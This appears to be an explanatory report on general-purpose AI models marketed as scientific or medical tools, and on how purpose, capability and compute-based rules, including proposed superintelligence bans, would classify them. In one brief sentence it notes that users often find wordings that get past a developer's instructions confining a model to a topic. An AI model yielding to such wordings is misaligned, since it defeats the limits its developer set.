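# Rebranding general-purpose AI models as scientific or medical tools

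## General-purpose models, domain labels and exemptions by purpose

AI developers sell general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of unrelated tasks, under names that tie them to science or medicine. OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health to consumers and GPT-Rosalind to drug researchers, and Anthropic offers Claude for Life Sciences. A domain label is a name or stated use that ties a product to a field. Labels matter in law because many rules depend on the use for which a maker offers its product, and because people who want to restrict powerful AI usually want to exempt medicine and research. If a law restricts general AI and exempts medical AI, someone has to decide whether the exemption covers a general-purpose model with a medical name.

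### Narrow and general models

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the usual example of a narrow model, one that is trained for a single kind of task and can do little else. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, but it cannot summarise a paper about that protein or plan an experiment on it.

General-purpose models are trained differently from task-specific ones, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. The developer of a task-specific system starts with the task and a set of examples with known answers, and usually rebuilds the system from scratch for each new task. The developer of a general language model hides words in a vast body of text and trains the model to fill them in. To do this well, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which can then be used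 for tasks it wasn't trained on.

General-purpose and narrow models can work on the same subject. Protein design was until recently a task for narrow models, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's general models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. The same models also write software and prove theorems, so being very good at biology does not make them biology models in the sense that AlphaFold is one.

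### Four ways to make a domain product

The lightest way to rebrand a general-purpose model as a scientific or medical tool is to add a dedicated interface and standing instructions, which the model receives before every question. The model itself is unchanged, so it keeps all its other abilities. The developer can instruct it to decline off-topic questions, but users often find wordings that get past such instructions, and the developer can delete the instructions in a minute.

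Connectors go further by letting a model read from or act on an outside database or program. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery* advertises links to scientific databases, computational notebooks and reference managers, along with plugins that adapt ordinary ChatGPT to a researcher's field. Developers often also add stored step-by-step instructions, sometimes with code, for recurring jobs such as checking the quality of sequencing data. These additions remove none of the model's capabilities, and they expand what the product can do. A model that can query a database, run an analysis and file the result has more agentic capability (the ability to plan and carry out many-step tasks with software tools and little human direction) than the same model in a chat window.

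Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, does change the model itself. When the material comes from one field, the model may get worse at other things, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The effect varies a lot. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) reports that the average score of one open model, Apertus-70B, on general tests fell from 54.1 to 40.7 after medical training. Most of the fall came from a test of how exactly a model follows instructions. But medical training raised another model, OLMo-2-32B, by 1.7 points. Google's MedGemma-27B scores below Gemma-3-27B, the general model Google made it from.

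Developers can also restore abilities that a model lost during specialised training by merging it with a general model, which means blending the two models' numerical weights. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) reports that merging a clinical model with a general Llama model preserved both the clinical skill and the ability to follow instructions. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) covers eight combinations of model family and size, each given further medical training and then merged. On German-language tests outside medicine, the average score of each merged model matched or beat that of the model it came from.

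Larger models also forget less, according to *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), which found little to moderate forgetting in general models that developers had turned into coding and mathematics models. Commercial science products tend to start from a company's largest models, so their losses are probably small too. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the life-sciences model as comparable to the general GPT-5.5 outside biology. Unlike AlphaFold, even the Apertus model, which scored 41 instead of 54 across a range of general tests, is still a general-purpose model, though a weaker one. Wang and colleagues also classify fine-tuned models as general-purpose, arguing that fine-tuning modifies a working general model and keeps the internal representation that made it general.

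The remaining method is to restrict access. The developer vets customers, sells only to those with an approved use, and binds them by contract. This can lower the risk of misuse considerably, but the model remains as broad as before. Sometimes approved customers get a more permissive model than the public. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, and relies mainly on vetting to keep it from people who would misuse it.

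Developers combine these methods freely. None of them, on the evidence so far, turns a large general model into a narrow one.

### Purpose, capability and compute

Lawmakers have three main ways to decide which AI products a rule covers.

Regulation can depend on a product's stated purpose. US law treats a product as a medical device according to its intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers it, and EU law similarly relies on "intended purpose". This approach is attractive because harm depends heavily on use. A general model raises questions of discrimination when it screens loan applicants and different questions when it writes children's stories, so a single rule for the model would fit neither use well. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators normally target applications and consequences. The approach is weak because the maker writes the statement of purpose.

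Rules can also classify a model by its capability, meaning what it can do under any name. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and its competence at a wide range of tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so renaming a model doesn't change whether it meets the definition. But this approach requires measuring capability, and Wang and colleagues point out that scores on general benchmarks are often only loosely related to performance on real tasks. Many laws also lack a definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found a definition of general-purpose AI in only five of the twenty binding instruments it examined.

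Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that it serves as a proxy for capability because models trained with more compute tend to perform better, a pattern known as scaling laws. Regulators can also check compute more easily than they can test for generality. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", though the provider may contest this. South Korea's threshold is higher, so a model between the two thresholds falls into the European class but not the Korean one.

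A computation threshold can cover harmless systems and miss harmful ones. Wang and colleagues give the example of climate modelling, which may need enormous computation but threatens nobody, while a bot that spreads misinformation needs little computation and stays below the threshold. Better training methods also keep lowering the computation that a given ability requires. Wang and colleagues would accept technical thresholds only where rules about use are impractical, the risk is severe and plausible, and the benefits outweigh the harms. This would allow thresholds for catastrophic risks, where punishing someone afterwards may not help.

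A hypothetical product shows how far the three approaches can diverge. Suppose a law restricts powerful general AI and exempts medical products. A developer trains a general model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to train it further on cancer research papers and clinical notes. The developer connects the model to hospital records and sells the result as an oncology assistant.

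| The rule goes by | What officials examine | Result for the oncology assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Labelling and marketing, which offer support to cancer doctors | Exempt |
| Capability | Tests in many fields, where the assistant does about as well as the general model underneath | Restricted |
| Training compute, with a line at 10²⁵ operations | The developer's training records | Restricted if post-training counts (1.1 × 10²⁵ in all), free if it does not (9 × 10²⁴) |

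The split in the last row reflects a disagreement, noted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), about whether a threshold should count only the computation used in initial training or also the computation used later to improve and run the model.

### Category drift

A product's legal position can also change after the first decision. Category drift, a gradual change in what a legal category covers, can happen in three ways.

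The product may gain functions while its category stays the same. The oncology assistant might begin by summarising case notes. A year later it orders tests, and the year after that it writes its own analysis software and runs a research programme for days at a time. Each addition is plausibly medical, so if the exemption depends on purpose, no single update gives officials an obvious reason to review it, even though the product ends up as an autonomous research agent. General-purpose models are unusually prone to this because the developer can improve the underlying model for unrelated reasons, and every product built on it improves too.

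Lawmakers or regulators may instead widen the wording of an exemption, so that one for treating disease also covers healthy living, or one for drug research covers all of biology. They may have good reasons, since an old boundary can stop making sense as products change. Companies that stand to benefit will also ask for wider exemptions.

Enforcement can also lapse, even if neither the exemption's wording nor the products change. Officials may stop checking, or they may let a borderline case pass and then find it awkward to refuse the next one. This route is the hardest to see from outside because a decision to do nothing may leave no record, whereas changes to the text appear in an official publication and new functions appear in a company's announcements.

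### Exemptions under a superintelligence prohibition

These questions are more pressing now that some lawmakers want to ban the most powerful AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than humans. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories wanted the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Lawmakers introduced bills in the US and the UK in September 2026. Neither is law, and no superintelligence prohibition is in force anywhere.

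The US bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence based on capability and restrict the tier below it based on training compute. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes in the ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new federal department has set rules. The British bill also uses a capability criterion, which is whether a system can neutralise or circumvent human authorities. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that these very rarely become law.

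The American sponsors' summary mentions no exemption for science or medicine. Without one, a system that matched people across most fields would fall under the ban even if its developer called it a medical tool. The phrase about easy modification would help the ban cover a general model that is confined to medicine only by its instructions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design biological weapons among the "precursor" characteristics that the bill would also ban. A strong biology model could have that ability, so a scientific label might even draw attention.

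Pressure for an exemption is likely, though. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Alex Sobel, who introduced the British bill, contrasted AI's benefits for science and medicine with superintelligence. Both were drawing a political distinction, but a later draft could turn it into a legal exemption, and one draft treaty already has a medical exemption. A developer could then keep improving a broadly capable model under a medical or scientific name while the ban applied everywhere else. Since no ban exists to observe, this is an inference from how purpose-based categories have worked in other settings.

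Proving that a particular model is narrow is a difficult technical problem for inspectors. A drop on a benchmark, like the one in Apertus, shows that a model does worse on a test, but not that it has permanently lost the ability. Even a perfect test of narrowness would not fix a badly worded exemption. If the text exempts any AI offered for medical use, a general-purpose model sold to hospitals qualifies, whatever inspectors find.

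### Two readings of "rebranding"

The word "rebranding" suggests that a company has disguised a general model to escape a rule. Companies do shape products around legal categories. Wang and colleagues cite the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops had commercially useful traits but fell outside the definition, and they may have carried equal or greater risk.

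A more ordinary explanation for most scientific and medical AI products is that customers need things a general chat window doesn't provide, however good its model. A US hospital cannot share patient records with an outside company under a chatbot's consumer terms, because health-privacy law requires a contract that binds the company to protect the data. A laboratory wants links to the databases it already uses. It also wants tested procedures, because a mistake in an analysis can waste months of bench work.

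OpenAI's wider product range supports this reading. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) places the health product in a series of field-specific versions built on the same core models, including a study mode for students and a set of shopping features. OpenAI has a commercial reason to serve students and shoppers, and no one is proposing to exempt shopping from a ban on superintelligence. No such ban exists, so a company cannot have designed a product to evade it, although it may well have had existing rules in mind, such as those on medical devices.

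A company's motive matters less to the legal question than the word "rebranding" implies. One company might build a product for hospitals, with privacy terms and links to patient records that doctors asked for, while another builds one to exploit a purpose-based exemption. The two products would have equally good claims to the exemption, and both could use the same model.

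## Claude for Life Sciences and Claude for Healthcare: one model with added connectors

Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025 and Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. Both products use Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, rather than models of their own. Anthropic added connectors, written procedures for common jobs and, for hospitals, a privacy contract. It has published much of what it added, so readers can follow a medical task through the product and see what each part does.

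### The two launches

Anthropic says that before October 2025, scientists typically used Claude for single tasks such as writing statistical code or summarising papers. The company then wanted Claude to support all of drug development, from early discovery to sale, and added connectors to six scientific services. Through Benchling, where laboratories keep their records, Claude can answer a question with links to the original experiments. PubMed and Wiley's Scholar Gateway supply research papers, and 10x Genomics lets biologists analyse data from individual cells by asking in plain English. Claude already had connectors to office software, and Anthropic's *Getting Started with Claude for Life Sciences* lists the scientific ones alongside Gmail and Slack.

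The October launch also brought Agent Skills to scientific work. A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference material that Claude opens for a particular job. Anthropic's first scientific skill checks the quality of single-cell RNA sequencing data, which records which genes are active in each cell of a sample. A user can ask Claude to keep only cells with 200 to 6,000 active genes, because readings outside that range often come from dying cells or from two cells stuck together. Scientists can also write their own skills.

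In January Anthropic connected Claude to three reference sources that American hospitals and insurers rely on: the coverage database of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare; ICD-10, a standard list of medical codes; and the National Provider Identifier registry, which lists clinicians. Drug companies got connectors to ClinicalTrials.gov, Medidata's records of past trial enrolment and ToolUniverse, a library of more than 600 scientific tools. American subscribers could also connect their own medical records through a startup, HealthEx. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* that Claude requests only the categories of record that seem relevant to a question, such as medications or recent test results.

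Anthropic made the January connectors and skills available to all Claude subscribers, from individual Pro accounts to large companies. Subscribers do not have to work in medicine or science, though some connectors also require an account with the outside service. OpenAI, by contrast, sells GPT-Rosalind only to approved organisations.

### Privacy terms for hospitals

A hospital that wants to give Claude patient records needs a business associate agreement, the contract required by HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Anthropic used to offer this agreement only for its API, which programmers use to build Claude into their own software, and told customers to keep patient data out of its chat products. Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* extends the agreement to the Claude app, but only for organisations on the Enterprise plan. The organisation's main account holder accepts a standard agreement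 with a click and cannot reverse the change from the settings page.

The agreement still leaves out some features. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, needs extra configuration before a hospital can use it with patient data, which switches off its cloud functions. Customers on individual and Team plans cannot get the agreement for the Claude app. So a doctor with a Pro account can use the medical connectors but has no contract that covers patients' records, while a hospital can have both. The doctor's and hospital's services differ in contract and settings, and Anthropic does not mention any difference in the model.

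### One task, step by step

American insurers often require doctors to get approval, known as prior authorisation, before they will pay for a treatment. A reviewer at the insurer has to compare the patient's file with the coverage policy, which Anthropic says can take hours. Anthropic's sample skill for this job, *Prior Authorization Review Skill*, includes a practice case, a request to biopsy a 1.2 cm lung nodule.

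| Step | What the added parts supply | What the general model does |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The skill lists the connectors and documents required | Checks that the connectors are present and asks the reviewer for the files |
| Looking things up | The connectors return the doctor's registration, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy | Works out from the request form what to look up, sends the queries and reads the results |
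| Reading the file | The skill tells Claude to warn the reviewer if its confidence falls below 60% | Finds the relevant facts in the clinical notes, scan reports and laboratory results |
| Judging medical necessity | The coverage policy sets the criteria | Compares the evidence with each criterion |
| Recommending | A rubric, which the insurer can edit, sets the consequences of a failed check | Recommends approval, denial or a request for more documents |
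| Deciding | The skill lists what the letter must contain | Drafts the letter and a record of the review once the reviewer has confirmed or overridden the recommendation |

The connectors give Claude facts that it could not reliably produce by itself. A language model without access to the provider registry might accept a false registration number or make one up, and the skill includes an instruction not to invent data when a query fails. Deciding whether a radiologist's report and a few pages of notes satisfy a policy is harder, and it depends on the general model's reading comprehension, medical knowledge and judgement.

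The skill is mostly plain English, so other general models can use it. A public directory with a copy lists 94 installations on OpenAI's coding agent, 94 on Google's and 89 on Claude Code. These counts don't prove that the skill works well on those agents or that anyone uses it. But if a customer can move the healthcare part of Claude for Healthcare to a competitor's model by copying a folder, it is hard to treat the product as a distinct AI system.

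Anthropic advertises that its Prior Auth Review skill cuts a review from 30–60 minutes to under five and lets insurers approve 40–60% of clear-cut cases automatically, but it does not cite a test. In Anthropic's *How to use the Prior Auth Review sample skill with Claude*, a human reviewer verifies the checks. How closely anyone does so depends on the insurer, which can rewrite the skill, and one suggested variation is an "auto-approval mode". *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of large insurers in 16 states used AI for some operational purpose. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, worries in Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* that insurers may be wrongly denying care because nobody meaningfully reviews the AI's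 recommendations. Prior authorisation counts as health care because it involves a hospital and an insurer, but the work is mostly document review, and a lawmaker who exempts medical AI in the hope of new cures may not have it in mind.

### Evaluations of the general model

Anthropic's evidence that Claude is good at science and medicine comes from tests of its general models. The main example at the October launch was Protocol QA, which tests how well a model understands written laboratory procedures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for the earlier Sonnet 4 and 0.79 for humans. Beating the human score on these questions does not show that the model can run an experiment. The comparison with Sonnet 4 is more relevant here, because the nine-point gain came with a new version of Claude for all customers, including programmers and lawyers.

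In January Anthropic cited two medical tests to show that Opus 4.5, then its latest model, was a large improvement on earlier versions of Claude. MedCalc measures how accurately a model performs medical calculations when it can run code in Python, which is a general programming language and not a medical tool. MedAgentBench, from Stanford, measures how well a model completes medical tasks as an agent. These tests are little help in judging the new connectors, because they compare one version of Claude with another, not Claude with and without the healthcare additions.

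Anthropic openly says that the January features build on recent improvements to Claude's "general intelligence". If so, calling the product a separate medical tool accurately describes how people use it but is misleading about what it can do. An exemption based on purpose would therefore exempt the whole general model. Anthropic may well have trained Claude on a lot of biology and medicine, but every user of the model benefits from that training, whichever product they bought.

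Customers also use the life-sciences offering for work outside science. In Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams*, the drug company Sanofi says that about 60,000 employees use its Claude-based assistant every day, in departments from research to human resources. An official deciding whether the assistant is a scientific tool would reach different answers depending on the department.

### From connectors to a research agent

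Anthropic expanded the product in June 2026 with Claude Science, an app for running research projects. *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a "generalist coordinating agent" with more than 60 skills and connectors. The agent can start other agents, write analysis code and send jobs to a laboratory's computing cluster, using hundreds of graphics processors if necessary. It asks permission before using new computing resources, and a separate agent checks its citations and calculations. It can also operate narrow models such as OpenFold3, which predicts protein structures. These models make the system more capable without making it less general.

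Claude Science also has no model of its own. Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* calls it an app, "not a model", that runs on the same Claude models as the customer's ordinary subscription, with the same safeguards. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines and had started its own drug discovery programmes, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

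This is category drift in a real product, and it took about a year. In October 2025 the life-sciences label covered searching databases, drafting documents and fairly routine data analysis. By the following summer it also covered a team of agents that could take an analysis from raw data to a finished manuscript. As with the hypothetical oncology assistant, each addition plainly fitted the label. Anthropic had announced this direction at the start, when it said it eventually wanted AI models to make discoveries autonomously.

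The scientific label did not give customers access to Anthropic's strongest models, however. In August 2026 Anthropic explained that Claude Fable 5, its frontier model, passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less powerful Opus 5, because the same knowledge could help someone cause harm. The company acknowledged that this made Fable not yet usable for professional biology research. Programmers could use Fable for an entire job, but drug researchers could not, even in Claude Science. Anthropic has since enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life-sciences professionals, which it is setting up with the US government. Admission depends on who the customer is, and buying a science product does not qualify them.

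### General models against specialised clinical products

If the added parts supplied most of the ability, products built for medicine should clearly beat general models that lack them. Earlier research on this focused on medical fine-tuning. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes an early result, Medprompt, in which a general model with carefully designed prompts matched or exceeded medically fine-tuned models on standard tests. More recent work has not settled the question. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones, though the models also differed in age and size. On *PsychiatryBench*, Google's medical model MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedGemma did better at classifying disorders and worse at open-ended work such as planning treatment.

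Several studies have compared finished products, and their results conflict. The largest, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), favours the specialist product. It tested OpenEvidence, a clinical question-answering service popular with American doctors, against GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, using 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. Then 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions from their own specialty, without knowing which system had written which.

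The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude and Gemini both scored about −2, and GPT-5.5 scored −21. OpenEvidence's biggest lead was on source quality, at +39. It also won on questions from HealthBench, a separate collection, but by less (+14 on accuracy).

The study has some weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey and emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed it. The main set of questions came from doctors who had already chosen to ask OpenEvidence. GPT-5.5 may have been rated lower because its answers were brief, since they were the shorter of the pair 83% of the time and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. The general models could search the web, but the researchers did little to tailor the prompts for them and say the results should not be taken as the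 best those models can do.

Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reached the opposite conclusion in a study also published in June 2026. They compared OpenEvidence and another specialist product, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). A panel of three AI models graded answers to 500 benchmark questions. For another 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, three doctors from a pool of 12 graded each answer without knowing its source. The general models outperformed the specialist products on all three sets of questions.

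OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, which Oermann rejects, and pointed out that general models may have seen the benchmark questions and answers in training. The AI grading is also a problem because Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers when it acted as a judge. The 100 real questions, graded by doctors, are better evidence, and two outside experts interviewed by Spichak agreed. But those questions came from a hospital's ChatGPT system, so in each study the winner was the kind of tool that doctors had originally asked. Doctors probably ask a reference service and a chatbot different things, so both results could be right for their own set of questions.

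*AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* reports a blinded study across several hospitals in which raters preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device in the EU. The researchers still did not think any of the systems should be used alone. The result is awkward for a law that classifies products by purpose, since raters preferred a general chatbot to a product certified for medical use.

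In these studies, a general model with no medical additions was roughly competitive with OpenEvidence, the leading specialist product, sometimes behind and sometimes ahead. The choice of general model also matters a lot. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the gap in accuracy between Claude and GPT-5.5 was about 20 points, not much smaller than the 26 points between OpenEvidence and Claude. So most of the ability probably comes from the general model, and the added parts improve on it for particular uses. However, the studies compare whole products, so they cannot show how much of OpenEvidence's performance comes from its model and how much from its sources, instructions or layout, and none of them tested Claude with its healthcare connectors.

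### Why the added parts still matter

Customers have good reasons to pay for those improvements. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to its being engineered for a specific group of users, and its large advantage on sources fits that explanation. A doctor who can check a reference in ten seconds can use an answer that would otherwise be too risky to act on. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that OpenEvidence gives better answers than general models partly because of its references and a layout designed for clinicians.

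In research, the gains come from connecting tools and keeping records. Claude Science stores the code and software environment behind every figure, so a laboratory can reproduce a result months later. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, says the app cut the time for a set of genetic analyses of brain tumours to about a tenth, and his group validated the results independently. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, wrote about 20 custom skills to produce long literature reviews. A review used to take his team up to two years, and the team now has about ten. Anthropic selected these examples for its announcement, and neither scientist compared the app with the same Claude model in a plain chat window. Still, a model connected to a laboratory's data and computers plausibly gets more done than one that relies on users pasting in data.

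Some doctors use the two kinds of product for different tasks. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that OpenEvidence is good for looking up a drug dose. Rodman asks a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

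## GPT-Rosalind: a life-sciences model for approved organisations

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind, a separate version of its general model, for use in biology, and sells it only to organisations that pass a review. Anthropic's Claude for Life Sciences instead adds connectors and written procedures to a model that any Claude subscriber can use. GPT-Rosalind therefore has a stronger claim to be a scientific model, and OpenAI has published enough about it for outsiders to assess that claim.

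### OpenAI's science products

In September 2025 OpenAI set up OpenAI for Science, a programme to speed up research with its general models. OpenAI had also made a more specialised model, GPT-4b micro, for a project with Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing. GPT-4b micro was a scaled-down version of GPT-4o trained further, mostly on protein sequences. It was an experimental tool for protein engineering, and much closer to a narrow model than GPT-Rosalind is.

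OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 and named it after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents it as a "purpose-built" model for biology and drug discovery, and names Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the first customers. OpenAI introduced a second version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, in June. In September it took the series out of preview and made it available worldwide to eligible organisations, and at the end of October it published safety documentation for a GPT-6 version.

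OpenAI was also giving scientists its ordinary models at the same time. In July 2026 it announced a programme that offers 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers at selected institutions free access to its frontier models (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). A university chemist in this programme may use a general model for the same work a drug company does with GPT-Rosalind.

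### What "purpose-built" means

"Purpose-built" here means that OpenAI post-trained an existing general-purpose model on data chosen to improve its abilities in the life sciences. In the June system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, OpenAI describes GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as "incrementally trained from GPT-5.5, our flagship reasoning model". Google DeepMind, by contrast, designed AlphaFold from scratch for biology.

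OpenAI did not publish scores for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 outside biology, on the grounds that its abilities there match GPT-5.5's. Readers have to take the company's word for this, but it has little reason to exaggerate, since drug companies would still buy a specialised model that was worse at unrelated tasks such as poetry. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* does advertise one general ability, describing the new model as combining GPT-5.5's skill at coding and using software tools with stronger chemistry and genomics.

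OpenAI treats the model in much the same way in its risk assessment. It checks whether each new model could speed up AI research, a risk it calls AI self-improvement. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5 it reused the result for GPT-5.5, reasoning that the extra biology data had nothing to do with that ability. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also has sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, risks that nobody would need to assess for AlphaFold.

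A model for drug research probably has to be general to be worth buying. LifeSciBench, a test OpenAI designed around the daily work of life scientists, includes a question about a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The model has to judge whether a trial in 12 boys would persuade the US drug regulator to grant early approval. To answer well, it should point out that the laboratory test cannot distinguish the therapy's protein from the patient's own, that boys of this age may improve without treatment, and that comparing them with patients from an outside registry is a poor substitute for a randomised trial. This takes molecular biology, medicine, statistics and some knowledge of how regulators think, so a narrow model of muscle proteins could not attempt it.

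OpenAI's system card does not disclose the amount or sources of the biology data, the training method or the computation used for the extra training. The launch announcement for the original GPT-Rosalind does not name the base model. It was probably GPT-5.4, since OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind with that model, but the company did not confirm this. The missing computation figure could matter under a law that counts post-training towards a threshold, but it may make little difference in practice because GPT-5.5's own training probably already exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

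### How much the biology training added

OpenAI's launch results were good, but they are weak evidence that specialisation helped. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, which tests research work such as finding papers, querying databases and designing laboratory protocols. Two equally good models would often split 11 tasks six to five by luck, so the count alone shows very little. The size of the gains is more informative. OpenAI says the most notable improvement was on CloningQA, in which a model must design all the DNA and enzymes for copying a gene. A large gain on one demanding task suggests that the training taught the model something specific.

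The other prominent launch result came from a test with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies. GPT-Rosalind had to predict what RNA sequences do and generate new ones. The sequences were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. OpenAI compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts on prediction and around the 84th on generation.

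Reporting the best of ten attempts can raise a score considerably. If each of the model's attempts were no better than a score picked at random from the experts' results, the best of ten would still land, on average, at about the 91st percentile. Against that baseline, the prediction result is good and the generation result is unremarkable. The baseline is somewhat harsh, because ten attempts by one model tend to resemble each other and so gain less from repetition. The experts may also have had several tries, but OpenAI does not say. A laboratory that can afford to test ten candidates may not care, since it only needs one that works.

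A more basic problem with using the Dyno test to judge specialisation is that OpenAI reports no score for a general model. GPT-Rosalind ran inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, during the test, so it could write and run code. GPT-5.4 might have done nearly as well there, or much worse, and comparing GPT-Rosalind with people doesn't show which.

The June results are much more useful because they compare GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with the model OpenAI made it from, so the difference between the two scores is roughly the effect of the biology training. The last column of the table comes from the product page, OpenAI's *Rosalind*, which advertises gains in "performance per token". A token is a fragment of text, and a model that reaches an answer in fewer tokens is cheaper to run.

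| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Gain in points | Advertised gain per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench (turning molecules into drugs) | 25.1% | 27.5% | 2.4 | 18.0% |
| GeneBench (long genomics analyses) | 20.4% | 21.6% | 1.2 | 53.7% |
| LifeSciBench (everyday research work) | 58.8% | 63.4% | 4.6 | 4.42% |
| LabWorkBench (predicting and fixing experiments) | 55.8% | 63.2% | 7.4 | 19.6% |

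The most impressive advertised figure, a 53.7% gain on GeneBench, comes from the test where the model's score improved least. The score rose by 1.2 points while token use fell by 31%, and the 53.7% is the gain in score per token. The saving would be useful to a laboratory with large datasets. But the biology training reduced the tokens the model uses for genomics far more than it improved the results, and both versions still fail nearly four times out of five.

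OpenAI designed all four tests, though it brought in outside experts to judge LifeSciBench. The data behind LabWorkBench is private, so outsiders cannot repeat that test. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, notes that the published LifeSciBench ranking includes Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but omits Anthropic's models. These are reasons to doubt that GPT-Rosalind leads the field. They matter less for the comparison with GPT-5.5, because a company selling a specialised model would be expected to overstate the gap, yet OpenAI reports a modest one.

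The system card also reports six tests of dangerous biological abilities, where the results are more mixed. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did clearly better than GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench (53% against 44%), in which the model has to find the error in an experiment that scientists describe. It scored slightly higher on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and on a protein-binding test that both models failed almost completely. The models were within a point of each other on two other tests, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was 2.5 points worse on virology. OpenAI explains that it did not specifically train the model on virology, so the model's specialisation covers only parts of biology.

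OpenAI ran the same six tests on GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computation on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 50% on TroubleshootingBench, closing more than half of the gap, and beat GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by four points on virology. Customers can therefore get some of the improvement in biology by using more computation with the general model, though GPT-Rosalind needs less where its training applies.

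General models are also improving quickly at biology. In November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design proteins and redesign the parts of an antibody that attach to a target, a central task in drug development. Five months earlier, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had scored 3% at picking the one protein that binds from five similar candidates. The tasks are different, so these results are not directly comparable. Still, a science model that leads its own base model by a few points could easily fall behind the next general model, and OpenAI has responded by rebuilding GPT-Rosalind on newer models. Each rebuild also brings in the new base model's coding and mathematics abilities, which is another case of category drift.

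### Tools that work with any OpenAI model

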